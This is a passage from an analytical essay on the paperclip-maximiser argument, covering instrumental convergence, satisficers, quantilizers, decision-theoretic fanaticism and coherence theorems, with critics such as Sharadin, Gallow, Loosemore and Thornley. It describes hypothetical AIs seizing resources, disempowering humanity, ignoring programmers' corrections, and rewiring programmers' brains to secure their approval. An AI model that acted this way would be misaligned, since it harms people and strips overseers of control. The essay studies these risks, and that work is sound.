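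Now suppose that each check costs 0.0001 in utility. The sixth check gains 0.00016 and is worth making, but the seventh gains only 0.00008 and isn't. The machine therefore stops after six checks, about 99.98% sure. If the cost were ten times lower, it would stop after nine. Even a tiny cost is enough to stop the machine here, because the gains shrink so quickly. Bostrom allows for this when he says that the agent could go on without limit if that had "no relevant cost" to it.

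A cost "to the agent" is the loss of something the machine wants. If the machine dismantles a town to build measuring equipment, the terrible harm to the townspeople affects its decision only if its utility function counts that harm or if they can fight back. The machine might also want to save electricity, get on with another job or leave people unharmed, and any of these goals could stop it if it carried enough weight. If the machine valued the town at 0.0001 and had to destroy it to carry out the first check, which is worth 0.005, it would go ahead.

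The example also depends on the machine always having some doubt it can remove. If it suspected that its memory was faulty and had no way of testing it, further checks would eventually stop reducing its doubt. It would then have no reason to continue, but it would also have no reason to stop unless continuing had some drawback.

### Goals and choices with limits

*Superintelligence 12* suggests several features that might discourage endless expansion. An agent might care only about the near future, dislike risk, or have goals that take few resources to achieve. One reader proposed the instruction to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or preventing the world "from going on as usual". The reader argued that a machine too confused to understand the second part would have no better grasp of "make ten paperclips". This is a good answer to the worry that the machine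 would misunderstand, but someone still has to make it care about the world going on as usual, which is a much broader goal than making ten paperclips. A maximiser would also want to be as sure as possible that it had met the second part, so it might never finish checking.

We could instead change how the machine chooses. The economist Herbert Simon observed that people often satisfice, meaning they take an option that is good enough. If our machine accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, it can stop without a single check, because its 32 paperclips already give it 0.99. In the reading group, one participant predicted that an intelligent machine would satisfice just as people do. Another replied that if a best option exists, it makes sense to take it.

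Satisficing permits moderation but doesn't guarantee it. A plan to turn the Earth into inspection equipment also scores above 0.95, so a satisficer could adopt it if it found that plan first. It might also build a maximiser to do the job, if that seemed the easiest way to get a good enough result.

A quantilizer, a design proposed by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, deals with some of this by limiting which plans the machine is likely to pick. It starts from a large collection of ordinary plans, such as those human workers might come up with. It ranks them by expected utility, keeps the top 1%, say, and picks one of those at random. Suppose one in a million of the ordinary plans would be disastrous. Even if all of the disastrous ones rank in the top 1%, the chance of picking one is 1 in 10,000. A maximiser would certainly pick a disastrous plan if it had the highest score.

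This safety depends on the original collection, and the machine gives up some performance to get it. The small risks also add up, so over 10,000 independent choices at those odds, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%. Still, both designs show that how a machine chooses matters as much as its goal. Some theorists argue that a rational agent has to maximise something, and if they are right, designs like these may be harder to keep stable than they look.

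### What single-minded pursuit requires

Putting this together, a machine that pursues one goal at the expense of everything else, without ever stopping, would have to meet five conditions:

- It has a final goal that stays the same.
- It chooses by maximising, so it takes the best plan it can find even when others are good enough.
- Its goal always leaves something to gain, if only a little more certainty.
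- It has no competing final goal, and faces no cost, that outweighs the gain.
- It has the power to act unopposed.

The orthogonality thesis allows for a machine that meets the first four conditions but gives us no reason to expect one. Bostrom uses goal-content integrity to argue for the first condition, and his footnote about the 32 paperclips supports the third. He mostly assumes that the machine maximises, and he stipulates a single final goal in his examples. A singleton meets the fifth condition by definition.

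Nobody can punish a powerful machine, so it faces fewer bad consequences for pursuing its goal. The fifth condition therefore makes the fourth easier to meet.

A machine that doesn't meet one of the conditions could still be dangerous, so it is easier to argue that a superintelligence wouldn't be a perfect fanatic than that we would survive it. A machine that stopped after converting the Solar System into paperclip factories would have limited its pursuit of the goal, but it would still have killed everyone. A machine with several final goals could be just as dangerous if none of them concerned people.

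### Do most goals favour extreme wealth?

Few critics deny that resources are often useful, but they argue that this isn't enough to support predictions of catastrophe. A machine could want some extra computing power without going so far as to disempower humanity. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI depends on a strong version of instrumental convergence, which the usual informal arguments and mathematical theorems fail to establish.

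Nathaniel Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions what it means for an action to promote a goal. Bostrom needs the claim that trying to acquire extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal. This might mean that it raises the chance of achieving the goal, but then we need a baseline to compare that chance with.

Sharadin's example is Artie, an academic who wants tenure. Artie's chance is 95% if he publishes regularly, 75% if he publishes sporadically and 0.1% if he never publishes. He is conscientious, so before he decides, there is an 88% chance that he will publish regularly, a 10% chance that he will do so sporadically and a 2% chance that he won't publish at all. His overall chance of tenure is then:

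0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.91

If promoting a goal means raising its probability above this starting point, then publishing sporadically works against Artie's goal, because it lowers his chance of tenure from 91% to 75%. Sharadin finds this absurd, since publishing sporadically is far better for Artie than not publishing. He proposes always naming the alternative. Publishing sporadically promotes tenure compared with not publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly.

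Sharadin then applies this to resources. Acquiring extreme amounts would serve almost any goal better than acquiring none, but that is dangerous only if a superintelligence has no other options. Similarly, for almost any goal a man called Brett might have, he would do better by eating people than by eating poison, but this gives us no reason to avoid him. Acquiring extreme rather than moderate amounts would be alarming, but Sharadin argues that many goals don't call for it. For someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now, one dollar is as good as a million. For someone who wants to be middle-class, great wealth would defeat the purpose. He reaches the same conclusion if promoting a goal means making the world more like the one the goal describes, since an extra dollar doesn't bring a millionaire any closer to having gum.

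Naming the alternative does not seem to weaken Bostrom's argument. An expected utility maximiser compares its options anyway, so he could accept everything Sharadin says about Artie. The serious challenge is that many goals need only moderate resources. Bostrom replies to it in his footnote about the 32 paperclips, where he argues that a limited goal can behave like an open-ended one. For example, a maximiser that wanted to be as sure as possible of having gum could use the million dollars to buy several shops and guard them. Sharadin cites the footnote when he discusses open-ended goals like calculating pi, although its point is about limited goals. The reply does not work against Sharadin's own gum example, mainly because he wants the gum right now and becoming rich would take too long. The middle-class goal is a real exception, and so is the goal of using as few resources as possible,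 which the LessWrong Wiki also accepts as an exception.

Sharadin replies that Bostrom hasn't shown that most of the goals a superintelligence might have are open-ended. Sharadin also argues that extreme resources may be useful to have even when they aren't worth pursuing, because trying to get them is harder than seeking modest resources and can go wrong in more ways, some of them ruinous.

### Goals chosen at random

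In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow makes the same distinction between having something and trying to get it. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values his time more than the money. If someone says that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain power, they may mean only that power would be useful to it, and we can infer little from that about what it will do.

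A natural reply is that a superintelligence would find wealth and power much easier to get than Gallow would. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs of getting them are low is assuming something about the AI's desires. He is right about some costs, since an AI could hate interrupting its calculation of pi for even a second. But the risk of failure is also a cost, and a more capable agent fails less often at the same task, whatever it wants.

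Gallow then tests instrumental convergence mathematically. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, assumes that we know nothing about her desires, and asks what she would probably choose if she were perfectly rational. He treats her degree of satisfaction with each possible outcome as a separate random draw. For any two options, even seizing power and fetching some milk, she is equally likely to prefer either. If her only desire is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire resources would be irrational because it would delay the milk.

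With three or more options, some become more likely to come out on top. Gallow finds three such tendencies:

- Sia favours options that leave less to chance. An option with a certain outcome has the value of one random draw, which could be very high. An option that might lead to any of ten equally likely outcomes has the average of ten draws, which tends to be middling and so is less often the best.
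- In many decisions, she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them.
- She favours options that give her more choices later.

To see the third, suppose that Sia is offered a different prize each day for five days and can take only one, with the last compulsory if she has turned down the others. The first prize has a one in five chance of being the one she likes best, so there is a four in five chance that she will wait. Gallow shows that this needn't reflect a preference for power or survival. Suppose she can instead choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette after which, if she lives, she gets the same choice again. If she picks a whole plan and sticks to it, she will probably play Russian roulette, because more of the possible plans begin that way.

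Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence contains "some grains of truth" but at best weakly supports the prediction that superintelligence will lead to catastrophe. This conclusion depends heavily on what he means by random desires. If Sia's desire for each possible world is drawn separately, we can't infer from her liking for a world with 1,000 paperclips how she would feel about one with 1,001. She might also love a certain result and hate the only means of producing it. A machine that people would describe as wanting paperclips has much more orderly desires. It cares about one kind of result in a regular way, and control over the world would help it more often than it would help Sia. Gallow assumes random desires for the sake of argument, to take the orthogonality thesis seriously. He agrees that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want anything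 else, and he thinks we need empirical work on what real systems will want.

A reader of Gallow's online draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected that gaining control early and using it later would be very valuable for most random goals. Gallow replied that Sia, his hypothetical superintelligent agent, would have one bias toward seeking power and another against it, and that he was not at all confident whether she would seek it.

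In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) defends part of what Gallow doubts. He too uses randomly generated goals, and he assumes an agent that maximises expected utility. He argues that power is useful for most goals, but that we often can't say which of an agent's options would give it more power without knowing its goal. Suppose a machine can keep either its steel or its land, but not both. The steel would give it more power if it wanted to make paperclips, and the land would if it wanted to grow wheat. If we don't know its goal, instrumental convergence doesn't help us predict which it will keep.

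This uncertainty matters less for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Control of both the steel and the land would help the machine whichever goal it had. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts the behaviour of such agents better than that of weaker ones. This fits Bostrom's focus on a singleton. However, Tarsney says he is unsure how much weight to give the larger argument for catastrophe, partly because it may not be very hard to reliably remove unwanted tendencies from AI systems.

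## Is "fanatical" a fair description?

A machine that met all five conditions for single-minded pursuit would put paperclips ahead of everything else, including us. Critics who call this fanatical think such a machine would be too foolish or too deranged to count as superintelligent.

In *Critique of Superintelligence*, a series of five essays from December 2018, James Fodor complains that Bostrom often writes as if a superintelligence would be devoted to a single final goal. Fodor thinks this assumes that the machine has exactly one final goal, that it is motivated to achieve that goal, and that rational reflection can't affect either the goal or the motivation.

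Fodor also accuses Bostrom of conflating goals and motivation. A smoker can have the goal of quitting without the motivation to do it. People in a riot can be highly motivated and have no clear goal. A heat-seeking missile has a goal in some sense, but we wouldn't say it feels motivated to hit anything. Fodor asks how the two would be related in a machine.

Bostrom partly answers this by allowing that an agent may count as having a goal only if the goal has a working connection to its decisions. A simple planner that picks whichever plan yields the most paperclips has no gap between its goal and its motivation, unlike the smoker, who also wants cigarettes. But this answer makes it harder to know a machine's final goal. If having a goal means choosing by it, the designers' instructions aren't enough to identify that goal, and we have to find out how the machine actually decides.

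Richard Loosemore makes the charge more bluntly in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). One scenario he criticises comes from Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. In it, a superintelligence programmed to maximise human happiness might find it easier to rewire our brains so that we are happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build a world that suits us as we are. Loosemore says that if a person seriously suggested this, most of us "would question that person's sanity". He finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent if it makes the same suggestion.

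We would question the person's sanity because we know roughly what people want. Hardly anyone wants to live in a jar or put other people in one, so if someone suggests it, that is good evidence that something has gone wrong in their mind. The same suggestion is much weaker evidence of a fault in a mind that never had human wants. To show that the machine is irrational, Loosemore needs to find a fault in its reasoning, which he tries to do.

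*Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*, an essay from June 2023, calls the paperclip story a good metaphor for an unlikely scenario, in which a machine pursues its goal "with such fanaticism" that it cannot spare any resources for us. The essay predicts that highly intelligent AIs would see the danger of taking any one goal too far, just as people have learned to diversify their investments. It compares using all of humanity's atoms for paperclips to burning all the fossil fuels on Earth, and says "AIs will be smarter than that".

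People diversify their investments to protect their wealth. A paperclip maximiser would have the same kind of reason to spread its risks and save resources it might need later. It might even keep some humans alive for a while in case they turned out to be useful. It would then be pursuing paperclips more carefully, but it still wouldn't have a second final goal.

### A rocket is not determined to burn

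A reader of the essay objected that the words "monomaniacally" and "fanatical" project human psychology onto a machine. The reader compared an AI to the rocket in an urban legend about a man who fixed a solid-fuel rocket to his car, lit it and flew into a cliff. The rocket kept burning because it had no off switch, not because it was fanatical about moving forward. The reader argued that an AI is likewise just its code, so if the code maximises something, the AI will maximise it by every means available.

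This is right about feelings. Bostrom similarly warns that we have no more reason to expect "human-like drives and passions" in an intelligent system than in a car that "didn't want to start".

The rocket is also a poor comparison, though, because it won't turn to follow you if you step out of its path. A superintelligent paperclip maker would notice that you had moved and, if you mattered to its plan, change the plan. That ability to adapt is why people worry about it, and it is hard to describe without words like "goal" and "want". Fodor argues that such words get their meaning mostly from humans and other animals, so if an AI's goals work like ours, humans are fair evidence about them. If they work completely differently, he thinks we should find another word.

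Some readings fall between these options. Saying that a chess program has the goal of winning lets us predict that it will protect its king, but not that it will be upset when it loses. The AI researcher Rohin Shah suggested a similarly minimal reading in a comment on Fodor's essay, taking an AI's goals to be whatever process it uses to select its actions. He added that Bostrom's argument depends on an unstated assumption that this process is simple and consists of maximising some function. Shah disliked making this assumption about every superintelligent system.

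The rocket comparison also drew the practical reply that an optimiser without constraints, like a gun without a safety catch, would not be very useful. People could perhaps build one, just as they could connect nuclear weapons to an automatic launching device, but doing so would be stupid and they don't have to.

This rejoinder is a prediction about what engineers will build, and it is somewhat plausible because customers will usually want a machine that stops when they tell it to. But people also buy dangerous products without such safeguards, including revolvers, most of which have no safety catch. More importantly, the paperclip machine in Bostrom's 2003 essay is an accident, so the rejoinder is a reason to doubt that anyone would build such a machine on purpose, but a much weaker reason to doubt that anyone would build one by mistake.

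AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* makes a more careful version of the point. Businesses may well prefer goal-directed AI systems, but "goal-directed" is a vague term, and the kind businesses want may not imply "a zealous drive to control the universe". For example, a program that books flights could search hard for a cheap ticket without trying to make every ticket on Earth cheap.

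### Passion and priority

In everyday speech, a fanatic is someone with a passion that reasoning cannot change. Some intelligent people are fanatics in this sense. A comment on *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* points to famous intellectuals with fixed religious or patriotic ideals. The commenter is sure that some highly intelligent people would like to "tile the world with China, America, Christianity, or Islam" and will probably never change their minds. If so, high intelligence does not prevent fanaticism in humans, although these people's goals are less pointless than making paperclips.

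Bostrom's machine doesn't fit this everyday sense very well. Human fanatics generally believe that their cause is right, and they often refuse to look at evidence that it is failing. A paperclip maximiser need not believe that paperclips are good, and it would use evidence about wire, factories and human behaviour because it would make fewer paperclips if it didn't. It would be closed only to arguments that paperclips are not worth making. It could understand and even agree with those arguments and still not change what it does.

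The orthogonality thesis does not require the machine to enjoy making paperclips. If we imagine that each paperclip gives it intense pleasure, it seems more human, like an addict, and we can more easily see how a clever being could behave this way.

"Fanatical" can also describe a ranking in which one goal outweighs everything else. This is single-minded pursuit, and it is the meaning that fits Bostrom's agent. It doesn't require that the agent has no other goals at all. Suppose that a machine ranks plans by the number of paperclips they produce, and considers human welfare only when two plans are tied. It has to choose between an empty site for its factory and a site with a town on it:

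- If both sites would yield exactly a million paperclips, it picks the empty one.
- If the town site would yield a million and one, it destroys the town.

Exact ties between real plans almost never happen. So this machine cares about people, in a sense, but its concern would hardly ever affect which plan it chose.

### Desires of "overriding strength"

In reply to the motivating belief objection, Bostrom says that an agent could pursue any course of action if it had "certain standing desires of some sufficient, overriding strength". He describes what may sound like a fanatic only to show one way for the orthogonality thesis to be true, and he doesn't predict that a superintelligence will have such desires.

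A participant in *Superintelligence 9* pointed out that the strength of a motivation can only be measured against other motivations. So saying that a desire would override every motivating belief is the same as saying that motivating beliefs are weak. The participant concluded that Bostrom was making a trivial distinction, and that he might as well have relied on Hume's view that beliefs alone do not motivate.

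A paperclip machine also needn't be passionate. Suppose an agent gives each paperclip a weight of 1 and each human life a weight of 1,000. It will give up 500 paperclips to save a life, but not 2,000. Multiplying both weights by a million wouldn't change any of its choices, because only the ratio matters. The larger weights therefore don't make the agent want paperclips more fiercely in any sense.

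If paperclips are the agent's only goal, giving them a weight of a billion or a billionth makes no difference to its behaviour, because no other goal competes with them. Human fanatics, by contrast, also feel hunger, fear and affection, which their cause has to overcome. We are used to seeing single-minded behaviour only from people with a very strong passion, which may be why we imagine that the paperclip machine has one too.

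The everyday word "fanatical" would suit the machine better in one case, where moral beliefs motivate anyone who holds them and the machine has come to believe that killing people for their atoms is wrong. It would then feel some pull towards sparing us but would kill us anyway, because its desire for paperclips was stronger. That is much closer to a human fanatic who silences his conscience. Bostrom's remark about overriding desires covers this case, but the usual paperclip machine has no conscience.

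### Long odds and enormous payoffs

Philosophers also use "fanaticism" for an attitude to risk. A decision-theoretic fanatic prefers a tiny chance of an enormous payoff to a certain large one, and will do so however tiny the chance is, as long as the payoff is big enough. Suppose that a machine's utility is simply the number of paperclips it makes. It can have 1,000 paperclips for certain, or a one-in-a-billion chance of 10 trillion. The expected utilities are:

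- certain option: 1 × 1,000 = 1,000
- gamble: 0.000000001 × 10,000,000,000,000 = 10,000

So the machine gambles, and almost certainly ends up with nothing. It would still gamble if the chance were a thousand times smaller and the payoff a thousand times larger.

We can prevent this by giving the machine a bounded utility function, one that never rises above some ceiling. For example, suppose the utility of *n* paperclips is *n* ÷ (*n* + 1,000,000). More paperclips are always better, but the utility never reaches 1. The certain 1,000 paperclips have a utility of about 0.001. The gamble has an expected utility of about 0.000000001, because even 10 trillion paperclips have a utility slightly below 1. The certain option's utility is about a million times higher, and no prize could be large enough to make the machine choose the gamble.

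The ceiling has a drawback, however. Suppose the same machine is sure to get a billion paperclips, which have a utility of about 0.999001. We offer it instead a 99.9% chance of some larger number and a 0.1% chance of none. This gamble is worth at most 0.999, even if the larger number is a trillion trillion. So the machine turns down a nearly certain gain of any size to avoid a one in a thousand risk.

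In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call theories that permit this kind of choice timid. They call a theory reckless if it recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain. They show that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects is timid, reckless or non-transitive. A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

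A series of swaps shows why it is hard to escape all three. The first swap trades a certain prize for a 99% chance of a prize a thousand times larger. Each later swap multiplies the chance of winning by 0.99 and the prize by a thousand. Each swap looks like an improvement, but after 2,062 of them, the chance of winning anything is less than one in a billion. If every swap is an improvement and the ranking is transitive, the last gamble is better than the certain prize, which is reckless. To avoid this conclusion, we have to refuse one of the swaps, which looks timid, or give up transitivity.

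Some philosophers would rather accept fanaticism. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that avoiding it has worse consequences. One is that our ranking of gambles would depend on remote events that our choices cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt. His argument concerns moral value, where this kind of reasoning is familiar. Bostrom has suggested that reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of one per cent might be a hundred times as important as saving a million lives. If humanity's survival would mean 10¹⁶ future lives, that reduction would save an expected 100 million lives (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸). Someone can find this persuasive and still care about many things.

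Decision-theoretic fanaticism and single-minded pursuit can each occur without the other. The machine with the bounded utility function turns down the long shot but still pursues only paperclips. The machine whose goal is exactly 32 paperclips also has a bounded utility function, and it might never stop checking them.

Bostrom does not say whether his paperclip machine's utility is bounded, and the orthogonality thesis allows either. If its utility is the number of paperclips, it would be a decision-theoretic fanatic as well. This could make it easy to distract. The Earth contains enough iron for about 10²⁷ paperclips. Suppose a stranger promises the machine 10⁶⁰ paperclips from another universe if it leaves the Earth alone. If it gives this story even a one in 10²⁰ chance of being true, the promise is worth 10⁴⁰ paperclips in expectation, and the machine should accept.

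This problem is known as Pascal's Mugging. Relying on it for protection would be unwise, because other far-fetched stories could have higher expected utility than ours. A participant in *Superintelligence 9* thought that no agent with a realistic amount of memory could follow a utility function vulnerable to Pascal's Mugging, but didn't explain why. If that is correct, a real machine would need a bounded utility function or some other way of limiting the influence of tiny probabilities, such as treating them as zero, but neither would stop it from putting paperclips ahead of people.

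### Would the machine have common sense?

Some of the behaviour that looks most fanatical comes from taking a goal too literally. Bostrom imagines an AI given the task of increasing human happiness, which enslaves everyone and stimulates the pleasure centres of their brains. Fodor replies that any human could see this reading of the task is absurd. He thinks a superintelligence would see it too, because common sense is one of the abilities humans have. He argues that an AI without common sense might have absurd goals, but would also lack the broad abilities it needs to take over the world.

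Loosemore recounts an earlier dispute along these lines between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Bill Hibbard. Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose goal depends on a neural network trained to recognise smiling faces. If the network also responds to tiny pictures of smiley faces, a superintelligent version of the AI might fill the galaxy with them. Hibbard answered that this AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one.

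Shah's reply to Fodor explains what is wrong with Hibbard's answer. A program can contain all the knowledge we call common sense and still choose its actions by maximising some function. It will then follow that function literally, even if it knows what the programmers meant. Suppose we learned that someone had created our world so that evolution would produce creatures with as many descendants as possible. We would understand this purpose, but Shah doubts we would stop using birth control.

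We can see the difference in a small example. An AI has the task of making people happy, and its score is the number of smiles that its cameras detect. It also predicts, accurately, how likely its programmers are to approve of each plan once they see the results:

| Plan | Smiles detected | Chance of approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put on a free concert | 1,000 | 95% |
| Print smiley faces | 1,000,000 | 1% |
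| Rewire the programmers' brains, then print smiley faces | 1,000,000 | 99% |

If the AI ignores its predictions about approval, it prints smiley faces. The 1% in the table shows that it has understood its programmers, but the number doesn't affect its choice. Multiplying the two columns together doesn't help much, since the concert then scores 950 and printing smiley faces scores 10,000. A rule that excludes any plan with less than a 90% chance of approval eliminates the simple printing plan, but the AI will then rewire the programmers' brains.

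Yudkowsky thought it would be a very good idea for an AI to check its code against what the programmers intended, but he warned that an AI trying to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might do best by altering the programmers. Loosemore objects that an AI required to check with its programmers before acting would have to ask them before rewiring their brains. He asks whether greater efficiency excuses the AI from all its constraints.

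Yudkowsky and Loosemore seem to be describing different designs. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI maximises the programmers' satisfaction, and rewiring their brains is an excellent way to do that. Loosemore is right that an AI can't start with the rewiring if it can never break a rule to ask first. His design is safer, at least against this plan, but someone has to build the rule in and make sure that it covers subtler forms of influence, such as asking a misleading question.

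Loosemore's main argument is that machines like these contradict themselves. He says they follow a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", meaning that once they reach a conclusion, they cannot consider that their reasoning might have gone wrong. He thinks only such a doctrine could make them "so fanatical in their pursuit of efficiency" that Omohundro could compare them to sociopaths. But a superintelligence would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities contain errors and that it has to cut its searches short, so it could not also treat itself as infallible.

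Suppose the programmers tell the machine that its plan to put everyone in jars must be a mistake because it conflicts with what they intended. Loosemore says the scenario makes sense only if the machine answers "I don't care", which he takes to show that the machine believes it is infallible.

But the machine could give this answer without believing anything of the kind. If its goal is to do what the programmers intend, they have told it something important and it ought to listen. But a machine whose goal is to maximise a certain measurement of happiness can agree that its designers made a mistake and that its own reasoning often goes wrong. It can even accept their correction of an error in its plans for the jars. It still has no reason to abandon the plan unless they show that another would score higher. Its beliefs are therefore consistent, though Loosemore's argument does work against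 a machine that means to do what we want and refuses to be corrected.

Loosemore anticipates the accusation that he is treating the machine as human. He says he is asking only for logical consistency and needs no claims about human values. That would be a good defence if he had found an inconsistency. But his argument depends on the machine treating a conflict with its programmers' intentions as an error, which consistency alone doesn't require.

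He also argues that the problem is specific to one type of design, in which a system reasons with explicit statements and maximises expected utility. He prefers systems in which many simple parts adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. In such a system, no single goal statement can cause the problem by itself, because many other considerations affect every decision. He thinks human minds work this way, so in 2014 he counted about seven billion working examples of this design and none of the first near human level.

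This is a good reason to doubt that the simple planner is a reliable guide to future AI. It is less convincing as a cure for fanaticism, because Loosemore's examples include humans, some of whom have been fanatics. He also predicts that a badly designed logical AI would notice its contradiction and redesign itself. In the paper's abstract, he says it would "make itself safe", but *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the argument, says only that it would become less unstable and "(probably) safer".

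*Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* is optimistic about literal-mindedness for a different reason. Engineers already know that a learning system can fit its training examples too closely and do worse on new ones. They have standard remedies, such as stopping training early or penalising extreme solutions, and often only have to adjust a single setting. A commenter replied that nobody has comparable remedies for AI with general human-level intelligence or beyond. The remedies also depend on new examples that reveal the problem, so if a plan looks good by every measure the engineers have, they won't know they should have stopped earlier.

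Shah expected that advanced AI would interpret its goals with common sense, because people would work to make it do so. He denied only that the ability to use common sense would be enough to ensure this. Fodor answered that engineers had used techniques that maximise a function for decades without coming close to human-level AI. That answer is much less convincing now, because developers have built today's most capable systems by optimising numerical scores in training. But it doesn't follow that the finished systems choose their actions by maximising those scores.

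The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer distinguishes whether a superintelligent AI would take instructions too literally from whether it would want to follow them at all. Common sense would help with literal-mindedness, but not if the machine understood us perfectly and wanted paperclips anyway. Conitzer argues that even if neither problem arose, it would be difficult to give a superintelligence sensible instructions.

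## Must a rational agent maximise a single objective?

Engineers could build a machine that accepts any plan that is good enough, or one that picks at random among the better plans. Some theorists doubt that a very intelligent machine would stay that way. They think a clever trader could get any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility to give things up for nothing, and that an intelligent agent would notice this and turn itself into a maximiser. If they are right, intelligence itself would lead to one of the conditions for single-minded pursuit, a condition that Bostrom mostly assumes.

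Their argument has three steps:

1. Unless an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility, it will sometimes make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards and better off in no respect.
2. A sufficiently advanced AI won't make choices like that.
3. So a sufficiently advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility.

People often add that such an AI will be strongly goal-directed, meaning that its pursuit of a goal explains most of what it does. They conclude that it will seek power and resist being switched off.

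### What the theorem shows

The mathematics behind this comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved a theorem in the 1940s about choices between lotteries. A lottery here is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem concerns agents whose preferences satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
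- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is good enough to beat B, and another is bad enough to lose to B.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers A to B, then it prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, and likewise for any other odds.

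An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if we can give each outcome a numerical utility such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

To see where the numbers come from, suppose Anna prefers a week in Rome to a week in Leeds, and a week in Leeds to a week at home. We give Rome a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. We offer her a gamble between Rome and home, and adjust the odds until she likes it exactly as much as Leeds. If that takes a 70% chance of Rome, Leeds gets a utility of 0.7. She will then choose Leeds over a 60% chance of Rome, but not over an 80% chance.

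Anna doesn't need to know any of these numbers. They summarise her preferences, and the axioms place no limit on what she prefers. She might like Leeds because of its museums, her sister and the cheap train fare, all of which contribute to the 0.7. So an expected utility maximiser can care about any number of things, even though it ranks its options on a single scale.

### Paying to go round in a circle

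The theorem doesn't explain why an agent should obey the axioms. The usual reason given is that an agent that violates them is open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look good to the agent but together leave it worse off. Yudkowsky (2019) begins *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, his main defence of this approach, by asking how anyone could know that an advanced AI would reason in probabilities when nobody has seen one. He then says that two people can like different pizza toppings without either being mistaken, but he thinks there is something wrong with circular preferences.

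Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 each time to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and 10 in cash:

| Swap | What it has now | Cash left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none yet | A | 10 |
| A for C | C | 9 |
| C for B | B | 8 |
| B for A | A | 7 |

The agent has A again and is 3 poorer. If the trader keeps making the same offers, the agent will lose the other 7. Most people would notice what was happening after a round or two and refuse to continue. They could refuse without working out which of the three things they liked best.

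A Dutch book exploits an agent's beliefs in a similar way. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain. It will consider 60p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and for a ticket that pays £1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker can sell it both tickets for £1.20 and pay back £1 whatever the weather.

In his 2012 paper, Bostrom denies that Dutch books give agents a strong general reason to remove every inconsistency from their beliefs. An agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that has a policy of never betting, loses little by leaving some inconsistencies alone, and it saves the effort of finding them. He was writing about beliefs, but circular preferences also do little harm if nobody offers the trades that would exploit them. So Bostrom does not use Dutch books to show that a superintelligence would be a maximiser.

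### The egg and the wedding album

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley denies the first step of the argument. He finds that none of the theorems AI safety writers have cited for this step establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about exploitation. Dutch book arguments are, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem is about avoiding policies that do worse in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. So the first step has to rest on money pumps, which need assumptions that could be false.

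Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose that a woman can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and that she doesn't prefer either to the other. If she were indifferent, as she would be between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to either option would make her prefer it. But adding a dollar to the egg might not make her prefer it to the album. If it doesn't, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap between the two.

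We can't describe her preferences with a utility function. The album would need the same utility as both the egg and the egg plus a dollar. The egg would then have the same utility with or without the dollar, but she prefers the egg with the dollar.

A trader might try to take advantage of this. The woman starts with the egg and a dollar. He offers her the album in exchange for both, and she accepts, since she doesn't prefer what she already has. He then offers her the egg, without the dollar, for the album. If she accepts again, she has lost a dollar for nothing.

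But her preferences don't require her to accept. She can follow a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she will refuse the egg alone. Refusing doesn't go against her preferences, because she never preferred the egg to the album. Thornley argues that this policy protects an agent from every money pump for completeness, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can think ahead. If it doesn't know which trades are coming, any loss may be due to ignorance rather than a fault in its preferences.

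In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives money-pump arguments for all four axioms. But his arguments for the other three assume completeness, so if Thornley is right, they don't show that an agent with preferential gaps must satisfy those axioms either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) agrees that the case for expected utility is weaker than writers on alignment have often assumed, and credits Petersen with a formal rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

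Some defenders reply that an agent with gaps would do better to commit in advance to ways of filling them, which would move it towards complete preferences. Thornley answers that they have considered only agents that follow one short-sighted rule, which is to compare each offer with what the agent has now and ignore what it turned down earlier. But the defenders do have a point, because once the woman has given up the egg and the dollar, she acts as if she preferred the album to the egg, and someone who saw only the second trade would not know that there was a gap.

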